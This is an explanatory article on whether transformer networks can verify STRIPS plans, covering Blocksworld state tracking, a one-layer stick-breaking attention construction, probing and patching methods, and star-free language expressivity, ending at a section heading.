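# Can Transformers Represent STRIPS Planning? Action Validity, State Tracking and What Trained Models Learn

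## What is a STRIPS plan, and what would it mean for a transformer to represent one?

STRIPS is a formal language for describing planning problems, in which an agent has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For each action, a STRIPS description lists the facts that must hold before the action can happen, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a prediction at each position, usually of the next symbol. A plan is also a sequence of symbols, so researchers can train a transformer on plans and test whether it applies the rules that make a plan work. This question is more precise in STRIPS than in ordinary language, because a short program can check whether any plan obeys the rules.

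STRIPS was originally a program, the "STanford Research Institute Problem Solver", which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented in *STRIPS* as a planner for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. An earlier planner by their colleague Cordell Green had described actions purely in logic, so it ran into the frame problem, the need for separate axioms about what an action leaves unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out in a technical note on the unfinished program that after every move of the robot, Green's system might have to prove again that a given box was still where it had been. STRIPS avoided this by adopting the convention that anything an operator doesn't list as changed stays the same. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) named this the "STRIPS assumption" and thought it arguably their key technical contribution, though they conceded that their treatment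 of the frame problem had been "vague and flawed" until a satisfactory semantics arrived years later.

### States, actions and plans

The 1971 program stored each state as a set of logical formulas and called a theorem prover to find out which operators applied. The version in use now is plainer. An atom is a single fact that is true or false, such as "block A is on block B", and a state is the set of atoms that are true; any atom missing from the set is false. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, write a problem as a tuple P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of atoms, A the set of actions, I the atoms true at the start and G the atoms that the goal requires. Each action a comes with three sets of atoms: its preconditions pre(a), its add list add(a) and its delete list del(a). The action is applicable in state s if every atom of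 pre(a) is in s. Applying it gives the successor state

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, s minus the deletes, plus the adds. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state that its predecessors leave behind and the last state contains every atom of G.

Papers disagree about the order of adding and deleting in that formula. Núñez-Molina and colleagues add first and delete afterwards, so an atom that is both added and deleted ends up false. Suda (2013) does the same in *Duality in STRIPS planning*, on grounds of mathematical elegance, but notes that the official rule of the International Planning Competition is the reverse. The order matters only when one action both adds and deletes the same atom. For example, the operator push(k, m, n) from the 1971 paper moves object k from place m to place n. It deletes "the robot is at m" and "k is at m", and adds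 "the robot is at n" and "k is at n". If m and n are the same place, deleting first leaves the state unchanged, while adding first leaves it with no location for the robot or k.

The push example also shows the difference between lifted and grounded actions. With its variables k, m and n, push is a lifted schema, a template that any suitable objects can fill. Replacing the variables with particular objects grounds it. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, define planning problems in the lifted form, with predicates and schemas over a list of objects, whereas Núñez-Molina and colleagues work with grounded actions throughout. The difference matters for a neural network because one trained on grounded actions can treat "stack A on B" as a single symbol, unrelated to "stack C on D", and must then learn the preconditions of each separately.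 A network that had the lifted schema could handle a block it had never seen. Object names are also arbitrary, and Fritzsche and colleagues calculate that a problem with eight objects and eight available names has 40,320 equivalent descriptions.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies plan verification, the task of deciding whether a given sequence of actions is a valid plan for I and G. A conventional program does this in one pass, testing each action's preconditions and updating the state as it goes. Finding a plan means searching among sequences, which is in general far harder (deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete). However, a program that can find plans can't necessarily verify them. In a world of stackable blocks, for example, a program can always reach the goal by moving every block to the table and then building the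 required towers from the bottom up, but this method doesn't enable it to judge a plan that somebody else wrote.

### A plan that fails at the third step

That world of blocks is Blocksworld. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, call it by far the most frequently used example in the planning literature since the 1960s, and say it has little direct practical significance. A hand picks up and puts down one block at a time. The standard file, *4 Op-blocks world*, defines four action schemas, and each action deletes exactly the atoms in its precondition.

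| Action | Needs, then deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |
| unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear |

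"Clear" means that nothing lies on the block and the hand isn't holding it. Suppose two blocks, A and B, are clear and on the table, and the hand is empty. The trace to check is pick-up A, stack A on B, pick-up B.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A is on the table; B is on the table; A is clear; B is clear; the hand is empty |
| 1 | pick-up A | the hand holds A; B is on the table; B is clear |
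| 2 | stack A on B | A is on B; A is clear; B is on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | pick-up B | none: the action is not applicable |

Picking up B has three preconditions. "B is on the table" was true at the start, and no action has changed it. "The hand is empty" was true at the start, became false at step 1 and became true again at step 2. "B is clear" was true until step 2, when stacking A on B deleted it, so the third action fails. This makes the trace invalid whatever the goal is.

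A checker that receives only the starting state and the three actions has to work out the later states in the last column by tracking which atoms still hold after each action. Changing one action can change whether the plan is valid. After pick-up A and put-down A, for example, both blocks are back on the table, so pick-up B is valid.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens. Núñez-Molina and colleagues make each grounded action one token. PlanGPT, an earlier planning model that Fritzsche and colleagues compare with their own, uses three tokens for an atom such as at(truck5, loc3). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual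 stream. Later layers can read what earlier layers added to the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The score S(i, j) = Q(i) · K(j) compares the query at position i with the key at position j, and is high when position j holds information relevant to position i. The head turns the scores into weights and sends position i the weighted sum of the values. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. In the models discussed here, a causal mask blocks all later positions, so the result at the third action can depend on the first two but not on the fourth. Núñez-Molina and colleagues use a strict mask, which also blocks a position's own entry.

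Ordinary transformers turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so every visible position gets some weight. A single match with score 5 receives about 97% of the weight among four positions with score 0, but about 13% among a thousand such positions. Theorists prefer an idealisation called hard attention, in which the head selects only the position with the highest score. In the version that Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe, ties go to the latest position. In the example, a head that looks for actions affecting "the hand is empty" finds pick-up A, which deleted the atom, and stack A on B, which restored it. If their scores are equal, softmax returns an even blend of "deleted" and "added", while hard attention correctly selects the stacking action. Because training needs smooth functions and hard attention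 isn't smooth, Núñez-Molina and colleagues use stick-breaking attention, a trainable rule that gives most of the weight to the latest position with a high score.

### Three claims under one word

"Transformers can represent STRIPS planning" might mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Representing a STRIPS plan might mean that some setting of a transformer's weights computes whether a trace of actions is valid. This is a claim about the architecture. A proof of it either constructs the weights or shows that the problem belongs to a class that transformers are known to be able to solve, and an impossibility proof refutes it. A large enough network could store the verdicts for any finite list of traces, so the claim is interesting only if one network must be correct on traces of every length. Proofs that such weights exist tend to rely on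 hard attention or exact arithmetic, and they don't establish whether training would find those weights.

Representing a STRIPS plan might mean that training finds weights that verify plans correctly. The evidence for this would be a trained network that passes a test shortcuts can't pass. Suppose a network rejects "pick-up B" only when the action just before it stacked something on B. It correctly rejects a plan that stacks a block on B and then immediately tries to pick up B, but wrongly accepts the plan if the hand picks up another block, C, and puts it down in between. A test set would miss this fault if the invalid action always came right after the action that made it invalid. Sarrof and colleagues therefore concentrate on plans longer than any in the training data, and argue that a transformer that cannot generalise to longer plans cannot fully learn verification from any finite amount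 of data.

Or it might mean that a trained model relies on such a computation when it gives its answer. Test scores can't settle whether it does, so one has to look inside the network. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They say it seems unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game.

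Machine learning researchers also use "representation" more loosely, for any internal activation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes a stricter definition, in which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. In the example, some activations would have to vary with whether B is clear, and the model's verdict on "pick-up B" would have to depend on them. It should also be possible for the model to wrongly accept the plan because those activations registered B as clear. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success. The third seems worth keeping for planning, since invalid plans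 most need explaining.

### Linear probes

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a network's activations contain a piece of information. They run the network on many traces, save the activation vector h at some layer and position, and label each vector with the truth value of an atom, such as "B is clear". The probe is a weight vector w and a constant b, fitted so that w · h + b is positive when the atom is true and negative when false. If the probe does well on new traces, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

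A successful probe is weaker evidence of learning if the information was already easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Blocksworld is an awkward case because every effect of an applicable action flips its atom's truth value. Sarrof and colleagues observe that in domains with this property, an atom's truth value can be found by counting. Start with 1 if the atom was true initially and 0 if it was false, add the number of actions that added it, and subtract the number that deleted it. For "B is clear" after step 2, this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the atom is false. This sum is a linear function of the input, so if the input contains the starting state and a legal sequence of actions, a linear probe can recover every atom from the raw tokens without a network. A successful probe on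 a Blocksworld model therefore needs a comparison with the raw input, or with a network whose weights are random, before it can count as evidence of what training achieved.

A good probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds, since later layers may ignore it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target, but changing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the output as it should have. This happened even when the probe for a toy transformer had exhaustive data. Probes with a penalty on large weights did much better when the researchers set the penalty according to how well such interventions worked. Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the features a probe shared with the model's own computation flipped the model's output far more often than removing the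 same number of features that only the probe relied on.

### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing those activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes one method, which takes two inputs that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the network on the first input and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards what the first input would have produced, the activation carries information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

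The two Blocksworld traces make a good pair because, of the three preconditions of "pick-up B", only "B is clear" differs between them. The invalid trace has "stack A on B" in the middle, where the valid one has "put-down A". Copying the activation at step 2 from the valid run into the invalid one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the verdict "applicable", and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for keeping that verdict. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are separate questions. They are separate here because an action is applicable only if all its preconditions hold, which is a logical AND. If the invalid trace had violated two preconditions, and the network stored them in different places, restoring one would not have changed the verdict. When an output stays unchanged, the patched activation may therefore be one of two that the network needs. *PatchLens*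 (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere.

A positive result is also ambiguous, because the patch at step 2 carries over everything that distinguishes the two runs at that point, including the fact that the last action was a put-down. To separate this from a record of the state, we can extend both traces with "pick-up C, put-down C" before the hand reaches for B. The tokens at those two extra steps are identical in both runs. If patching the second extra step at a middle layer flips the verdict on B, then the network has carried B's status forward to a position where the current action doesn't reveal it. If only a patch at step 2 works, the network probably attends back to the action that determined B's status and keeps no running state. Both would be legitimate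 ways to check a plan, but a probe trained only at step 2 would not distinguish them.

Even a state representation that passes such tests covers only half of a STRIPS description. The other half is the transition model, the rules that determine which actions are applicable and what effects they have. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to states and leave the effects of actions, which STRIPS specifies in add and delete lists, to future work. Testing for a transition model means following an intervention further along the trace. Suppose a researcher edits the activations after step 2 of the failing trace so that the network represents "B is clear" as true. The network's judgment of whether "pick-up B" is valid should change. If it also represents the effects of picking up a block, it should then reject "pick-up A" as the next action, because the hand is full. A failure would be harder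 to interpret, since the edit creates a state, with A on top of a clear B, that no legal sequence of actions could have produced in training.

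## How can attention heads check the preconditions of every action in a trace?

A checker can find the current truth values of an action's preconditions without working out the whole state. A STRIPS action changes only the atoms it adds or deletes, so each atom keeps the value given by the last action that affected it. We call this the last-write principle, by analogy with computer memory, where reading a cell returns the last value written to it. In the failing trace from the previous section (pick-up A, stack A on B, pick-up B), "B is clear" is false at step 3 because "stack A on B" deleted it and no later action has restored it.

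*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies the principle in its simplest form, a one-bit memory. Its flip-flop strings consist of instructions to write a bit, read it or ignore what comes next, and the correct answer to a read is always the most recently written bit. Each STRIPS atom works like one of these bits. An action that adds the atom writes 1, one that deletes it writes 0, and one that has it as a precondition reads it and requires it to be 1. Every other action ignores it. Picking up a block, for example, reads the atom "the hand is empty" and then writes 0 to it. Liu and colleagues point out that a single attention head can look up the most recently written bit.

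Finding the last write also works in domains where the Blocksworld shortcut of counting adds and deletes fails. In an example from Sarrof and colleagues, one kind of action puts a ball of some colour into a bag, and another removes all balls of that colour. If two red balls go in and one action then removes both, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, which wrongly implies that the bag still holds a red ball. The last action to affect "red is in the bag" was the removal, so the last write correctly shows that no red balls remain.

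Núñez-Molina and colleagues built the principle into a network called the STRIPS Transformer. Its single attention layer has one head for every atom, and each head checks its atom for all the actions in the trace in parallel.

### One head for each atom

Take a trace of actions a₁, …, aₙ. The head for atom p computes three numbers for each action:

Qₚ(i) = 1 if p is in pre(aᵢ), and 0 otherwise

Kₚ(i) = 1 if p is in add(aᵢ) or del(aᵢ), and 0 otherwise

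Vₚ(i) = 1 if p is in del(aᵢ), and 0 otherwise

The query Q is 1 if the atom is a precondition of the current action. The key K is 1 if an action makes the atom true or false, and the value V is 1 if the action makes it false. All three depend only on the action's name, because a STRIPS action always has the same preconditions and effects. The network can therefore store them in a table of parameters θ, with three entries for each pair of an atom and an action. In an ordinary transformer that receives each action as a one-hot vector, these entries are the query, key and value weights of a head with one-dimensional queries, keys and values.

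The head then scores each earlier action j against the current action i:

Sₚ(i, j) = Qₚ(i) · Kₚ(j) if j < i, and 0 otherwise.

The score is 1 exactly when action i has p as a precondition and the earlier action j affected p. The strict mask, j < i, keeps an action from attending to itself, which it must not do because its preconditions concern the state before its own effects. Without this mask, "pick-up B" would attend to its own deletion of its precondition "B is clear" and would always fail the check.

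Several earlier actions may have score 1, and only the latest of them matters. The head selects it with the stick-breaking rule, which turns scores into weights:

wₚ(i, j) = Sₚ(i, j) · ∏ (1 − Sₚ(i, k)), with the product over all k between j and i.

If any action between j and i has score 1, one of the factors is 0 and so is the weight on j. The output of the head is the weighted sum of the values,

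yₚ(i) = Σ wₚ(i, j) · Vₚ(j), with the sum over all j < i.

This output is 1 if action i needs p and the last earlier action to affect p deleted it, which makes action i invalid. It is 0 if action i doesn't need p, if the last earlier action to affect p added it, or if no earlier action affected p.

What remains is to combine the objections. An action is inapplicable if any of its preconditions is false, and a trace fails if any of its actions is inapplicable, so the network needs a logical OR over atoms and then another over positions. Núñez-Molina and colleagues use a version of OR that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1:

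y(i) = 1 − ∏ (1 − yₚ(i)), with the product over all atoms p

f(τ) = 1 − ∏ (1 − y(i)), with the product over all positions i in the trace τ.

Both formulas have the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. When the inputs are 0 or 1, they reduce to OR. The final output f(τ) is 0 if every action in the trace is applicable and 1 otherwise.

### Breaking the stick from the recent end

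Tan, Courville and colleagues developed this rule, called stick-breaking attention, as a replacement for softmax in language models (*Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, 2024). Others had used similar rules on a smaller scale. The name comes from a process in statistics that divides a stick of length 1 into pieces. The head starts at the most recent position and moves back, breaking off a fraction of the remaining stick at each position, set by the score there. If two earlier actions both have score 0.9, the later one gets 0.9 of the stick. The earlier one gets 0.9 of the remaining 0.1, which is 0.09, and 0.01 stays unassigned.

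Tan and colleagues compute each fraction with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the usual scaled product of query and key. A sigmoid gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches either. The STRIPS Transformer uses the product Q · K directly, so its fractions can be exactly 0 or 1. The later of two matches then receives all the attention weight.

The rule is suitable here because of its recency and because its weights may add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to nothing. Softmax weights always add up to 1, which would cause an error at step 2 of the example. "Stack A on B" doesn't need an empty hand, so the query of the "hand is empty" head is 0 and so are all its scores. Softmax would still put the full weight on the only earlier position, "pick-up A", which deleted the atom. The head would return 1, wrongly marking the stacking action as invalid because the hand is full, although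 stacking requires a full hand. A softmax network could correct this in a later step, for example by multiplying the result by the query, but a stick-breaking head returns 0 without that step.

Tan and colleagues tested the recency property on a task close to tracking an atom. Each sequence assigns values to variables, then repeatedly queries and reassigns them, and the network has to answer every query with the variable's latest value. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of 768 tokens. With softmax and rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, the network handled up to 128 pairs of variables and values. With stick-breaking it handled 192, the largest number they tried. They also plotted the attention weights of smaller networks. At the third query of one variable, the softmax head retrieved an outdated assignment, while the stick-breaking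 head retrieved the current one.

### The failing trace in numbers

The two-block world has nine atoms, so the network has nine heads. The action at step 3, "pick-up B", has three preconditions, and the heads for those three atoms have query 1 at that step. The table shows the calculation for two of these heads.

| Head | Earlier action | Key | Value | Score from step 3 | Weight from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
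| B is clear | 1: pick-up A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is clear | 2: stack A on B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the hand is empty | 1: pick-up A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 · (1 − 1) = 0 |
| the hand is empty | 2: stack A on B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The "B is clear" head puts all its weight on the stacking action, whose value is 1 because it deleted the atom. The output is 0 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1, so the precondition fails. The "hand is empty" head has two matches, each with score 1: picking up A, which deleted the atom, and stacking A, which restored it. The later match cancels the weight on the earlier one, so the output is 0 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 0. Averaging the two would have given 0.5, which doesn't show whether the precondition holds.

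The third precondition is "B is on the table". Neither earlier action affected it, so all keys are 0 and the head returns 0. The other six heads have query 0 and also return 0. Leaving out the six factors that equal 1, the result for step 3 is y(3) = 1 − (1 − 1)(1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1.

Step 1 has no predecessors, so no head can detect a violation there. "Stack A on B" at step 2 needs the atoms "the hand holds A", which "pick-up A" has just added, and "B is clear", which no action has yet affected. Both heads return 0. For the whole trace, f = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, so the trace fails.

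If the hand instead puts A down on the table at step 2, that action's key for "B is clear" is 0, so the head finds no match and returns 0. Like stacking, "put-down A" also restores "the hand is empty", so y(3) is 0 and the network accepts the trace.

### Why the answer is exact

Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that, for any STRIPS model M, a network whose parameters θ have the values defined above outputs the correct verdict on every trace. Because the parameters are 0 or 1, every score is 0 or 1. The weight wₚ(i, j) is then 1 only if action j has score 1 and no action between j and i does, so each head puts weight 1 on the latest match, or no weight anywhere if there is no match. The head outputs the value at that match, which records whether the action deleted the atom. The two ORs then combine the heads' outputs into the verdict. The proof doesn't depend on the number of actions, so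 the same parameters work for traces of any length.

The last-write principle depends on the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only the atoms it lists. If actions could change other atoms, a head that ignored every action after the last match could miss a later change.

If an action both adds and deletes the same atom, the correct value of V depends on which effect is applied last. Here V is 1 whenever the action deletes the atom, which fits the convention that deletes come last. Sarrof and colleagues use the opposite convention, which requires V to be 1 only if the action deletes the atom without also adding it. The same architecture works for both conventions.

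After the first failure in a trace, the verdicts on single actions can be wrong, even though the verdict on the whole trace is correct. Suppose the failing trace continues with "put-down B". The head for "the hand holds B" attends to "pick-up B" at step 3, which is supposed to add that atom, so it returns 0, meaning no violation. But the hand never picked up B, because the action at step 3 was impossible, and the network cannot cancel the effects of a failed action within its single layer. The verdict on the whole trace is still correct because every verdict up to the first failure is correct, and that failure already makes f equal to 1. During training, where the correct labels are known, Núñez-Molina and colleagues block attention to inapplicable actions so that their supposed effects don't distort the verdicts at later positions.

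Exact checking also requires parameters of exactly 0 and 1, because small errors accumulate in two places. The first is the final OR. If the network gave each of 100 applicable actions an inapplicability score of 0.01, the OR would return 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and a valid trace would be rated more likely invalid than valid. The second is the stick-breaking attention. If each irrelevant action had a score of 0.001 instead of 0, then after 1,000 such actions only about 37% of the attention would be left for the action that deleted the atom, and the head would return about 0.37 instead of 1. Núñez-Molina and colleagues avoid both problems by rounding the learned parameters to 0 or 1 before they classify new traces.

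### Starting states and goals

So far the network's input has contained only the actions. Núñez-Molina and colleagues define a trace as positive if, for every action aᵢ and each of its preconditions p, either the last earlier action aⱼ that affects p adds it, or no earlier action affects p. The second case assumes that p was true in the initial state. This happens to be correct in the example, because B starts out clear and on the table.

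Under this definition, an impossible trace can count as positive. In the trace "put-down A, put-down B", the first action needs the hand to hold A and the second needs it to hold B. No earlier action affects either atom, so the trace counts as positive, although Blocksworld has only one hand, which holds one block. In effect, a trace counts as positive if it would work with every atom true at the start. Because preconditions only ever require atoms to be true, that is the most permissive starting state, but it is often impossible.

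To supply the real starting state, Núñez-Molina and colleagues write it into the trace as a series of extra actions, which they call setup actions. There are three types:

| Setup action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| init-false | none | makes every atom false |
| init-p | none | makes atom p true |
| test-p | p | none |

The trace begins with init-false, followed by init-p for each atom p that is true at the start. After this prefix every atom has a last write, so the heads no longer have to assume that a precondition holds because nothing has written its atom. If neither block starts in the hand, the head for "the hand holds A" now attends to init-false and marks "put-down A" as invalid. The order of the init-p actions doesn't matter, because each one affects a different atom.

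To check the goal, the trace includes a test-p action after the plan for every goal atom p. This action changes nothing and is applicable only if p is true, so the trace fails if the plan misses any part of the goal. For example, suppose the plan is "pick-up A, stack A on B" and the goal is that A is on B. Five atoms are true at the start, so the full trace has nine actions: one init-false, five init-p actions, the two plan actions and one test. The head for "A is on B" has query 1 at the test, attends to the stacking action and returns 0. The same network now verifies both that every action is applicable and that the plan reaches the goal, because the init and test actions are ordinary STRIPS actions with their own entries in θ.

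The setup actions also let us check the state. The network never stores a list of true atoms, but a test-p action placed after any valid part of a plan shows whether p is true at that point. Núñez-Molina and colleagues use this method to extract planning models from a different network they trained.

They also tried a simpler encoding, with a single setup action for each possible starting state. This makes traces shorter, but the network needs a table entry for every starting state it encounters. With one init-p action per atom, the same few actions can be combined to form any starting state.

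### What the construction costs

Each head handles one grounded atom, so the network grows quickly with the number of objects. A Blocksworld with b blocks has (b + 1)² atoms and 2b² actions, mostly because any block can stand on any other. The table gives the size of the network without setup actions.

| Blocks | Heads (one per atom) | Grounded actions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
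| 3 | 16 | 18 | 864 |
| 8 | 81 | 128 | 31,104 |
| 20 | 441 | 800 | 1,058,400 |
| 100 | 10,201 | 20,000 | 612,060,000 |

Almost all of these parameters are 0, since an action in Blocksworld affects four or five atoms however many blocks there are. The four lifted schemas in the previous section contain the same information in a table of 18 entries. The STRIPS Transformer can't use this shorter form because it works only with grounded actions. Adding a ninth block to a world of eight requires 19 more heads and 34 more actions. The theorem therefore covers traces of any length, but only over a fixed set of objects.

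The heads also do a lot of redundant work. For a plan of 100 actions over eight blocks, they compute about 400,000 scores, because they compare every action with every earlier one for each of the 81 atoms. A conventional checker needs fewer than 800 small operations, since no Blocksworld action has more than eight preconditions, add effects and delete effects in total. But it has to process the actions in order, whereas the heads can process all positions at once.

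How far the construction applies to ordinary transformers depends on the attention rule. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a result by Michael Hahn that explains why theorists so often avoid softmax. If a softmax transformer has fixed parameters, bounded position embeddings and layers without abrupt jumps, changing one input symbol changes its output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. But a plan checker must reverse its verdict on "pick-up B" when "stack A on B" is replaced with "put-down A", even if a thousand moves of other blocks come in between.

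Yang and colleagues show that softmax can approximate hard attention if one of these conditions is dropped. For scores s of 0 and 1, one of their recipes amounts to replacing the score at position j with γ(2ns + j), where γ is a constant that controls the precision. The term 2ns puts every match above every non-match, and the term j puts later matches above earlier ones. The error is then at most 4e^−γ times the largest value, which is under 3% for γ = 5. But the factor 2n has to grow with the length of the trace. With γ = 5, a match adds 1,000 to the score for a trace of 100 actions and 10,000 for a trace of 1,000. Ordinary transformers don't rescale their scores like this, but they do have layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and which Yang and colleagues list as another way round Hahn's result. Hahn's result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary transformer can't check plans,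 though it does mean that the exact construction doesn't carry over to softmax unchanged.

Sharper attention alone wouldn't be enough, because the head must also break ties in favour of the later action. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, explains that with limited numerical precision, scaling up the scores can make every weight round to zero except those on the highest-scoring positions. Softmax then matches average-hard attention exactly, which splits its weight evenly between ties, so the "hand is empty" head would again produce the useless 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that tie-breaking is easy to get wrong even with hard attention. In a simplified model with one layer and linear position encodings, a head can concentrate its attention on the wrong position unless its weight matrices satisfy an exact condition. The transformers they trained on flip-flop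 strings made occasional errors on unusual sequences, although the architecture can represent the lookup. Stick-breaking needs no position encodings, since the order of the actions is built into the rule.

Stick-breaking attention can work well in language models. Tan and colleagues used it to train models with one and three billion parameters, which averaged 59.5 and 64.1 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8 and 63.3 for softmax models trained on the same data. However, training was slower. Their one-billion-parameter model processed 21 billion tokens a day, 29% fewer than with an optimised softmax implementation.

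Besides its attention rule, the STRIPS Transformer differs from a standard transformer in having no feed-forward network or residual stream, and in multiplying the heads' outputs instead of adding them. Calling it "one layer" is also slightly generous, because the final OR gathers results from all positions, which an ordinary transformer would do with attention. When Núñez-Molina and colleagues write the same procedure in B-RASP, a small programming language that describes hard-attention transformers, that last step is a second attention operation.

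## Which kinds of planning domain can a transformer express in principle?

The STRIPS Transformer is a single, rather unusual network. To find out which planning domains transformers can handle in general, theorists treat plan verification as a problem about formal languages, which are sets of strings over a fixed alphabet. If each grounded action is one symbol, the valid plans of a planning problem form a formal language, and verifying a plan means deciding whether its string belongs to that language. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) compares versions of STRIPS by the formal languages they can express. Other researchers have studied transformers in the same way, so the two sets of results can be compared.

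### B-RASP and the star-free languages

On the transformer side, the central result comes from Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. They use B-RASP, a small programming language whose only data are rows of zeros and ones, with one entry for each position in the input. A program starts with one row per symbol, which has a 1 wherever that symbol occurs. Each line then computes a new row. It can combine earlier rows position by position with AND, OR and NOT, or it can use an attention operation:

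P(i) := ▶ⱼ [M(i, j), S(i, j)] V(i, j) : D(i).

For each position i, this operation selects the latest position j that satisfies both the mask M and the score S. P(i) is then the value V(i, j), or the default D(i) if no position qualifies. A second operation does the same with the earliest such position. The last entry of the last row is the program's answer.

In the program that Núñez-Molina and colleagues wrote for STRIPS, checking an atom p takes one line:

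Yₚ(i) := ▶ⱼ [j < i, Qₚ(i) ∧ Kₚ(j)] Vₚ(j) : 0.

Q, K and V mean the same as in the STRIPS Transformer, and the line gives the same result as the head for p. It returns the default of 0 where that head would find no match. The program then combines the atoms with OR and uses one more attention operation to check for a violation anywhere in the trace. More atoms make the program longer, but it never needs more than two attention operations in succession.

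Yang and colleagues prove that every B-RASP program can be converted into a transformer with masked hard attention, and every such transformer into a B-RASP program. They also prove that these programs recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are those that can be built from single symbols using a finite number of unions, concatenations and complements. The definition leaves out the Kleene star, the regular-expression operator for "repeat any number of times".

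Some languages that are usually written with a star are still star-free. In a Blocksworld with a single block, A, that starts on the table and has to end there, the valid plans are (pick-up put-down)*, any number of pick-ups each followed by a put-down. These plans can be described without the star as the sequences of the two actions that don't start with a put-down, end with a pick-up or contain the same action twice in a row. By contrast, (aa)*, the set of even-length strings of a's, is regular but not star-free, because no finite combination of such exclusions separates even lengths from odd ones in general.

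The theorem assumes that each head attends to exactly one position, that the network has no position embeddings and that the mask is strict, meaning that no position can attend to itself. Yang and colleagues show that without a strict mask, the network can recognise only those star-free languages in which repeating a symbol makes no difference. The applicable action sequences in Blocksworld don't form such a language, because "pick-up A" is applicable at the start and "pick-up A, pick-up A" is not.

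### Set, clear or hold

*On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL* (Lin and Bercher, 2022) proves that the valid plans of any STRIPS instance form a star-free language. So for every STRIPS instance, some masked hard-attention transformer can verify plans of any length. The B-RASP program above shows what such a transformer computes.

An action can set an atom to true, set it to false or leave it unchanged. A sequence of actions, however long, has one of the same three effects, because the last action that sets the atom determines its value, and if no action sets it, the atom keeps the value it had. No sequence can therefore toggle an atom, which would mean making it false if it was true and true if it was false.

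If a sequence w leads from state s to a different state s′, every atom that w affects has the value w gives it in s′. Applying w again, if it is applicable, therefore leaves s′ unchanged. Tracking whether w has been applied an odd or even number of times would require a cycle in which w takes s to s′ and then s′ back to s. By a classical theorem, finite automata in which no sequence causes such a cycle recognise exactly the star-free languages.

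Blocksworld is consistent with this, even though every effect there flips its atom's truth value, because the action's name alone determines whether the atom becomes true or false. "Stack A on B" always makes "B is clear" false, and its precondition guarantees that the atom was true before. To make B clear again, the plan needs a different action.

Some star-free languages are not the set of valid plans of any STRIPS problem. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, by Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a language whose only plan is *aa*. No STRIPS problem has exactly this plan, because the second *a* changes nothing, so if *aa* reaches the goal then *a* alone does too. Höller and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which the valid plans use *a*, *b* and *c* once each, in any order except *abc*. Each action comes first in at least one permitted order, so each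 is applicable at the start. In *cab*, *b* comes directly after *a*, so *a* doesn't delete any precondition of *b*. Similarly, *acb* and *bca* show that neither *a* nor *b* deletes a precondition of *c*. So *abc* is applicable as well. It also reaches the goal, because each action comes last in at least one permitted order, so none of them deletes a goal atom. Both languages are finite and therefore star-free, so a hard-attention transformer could recognise them although STRIPS can't describe them.

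### Lights Out

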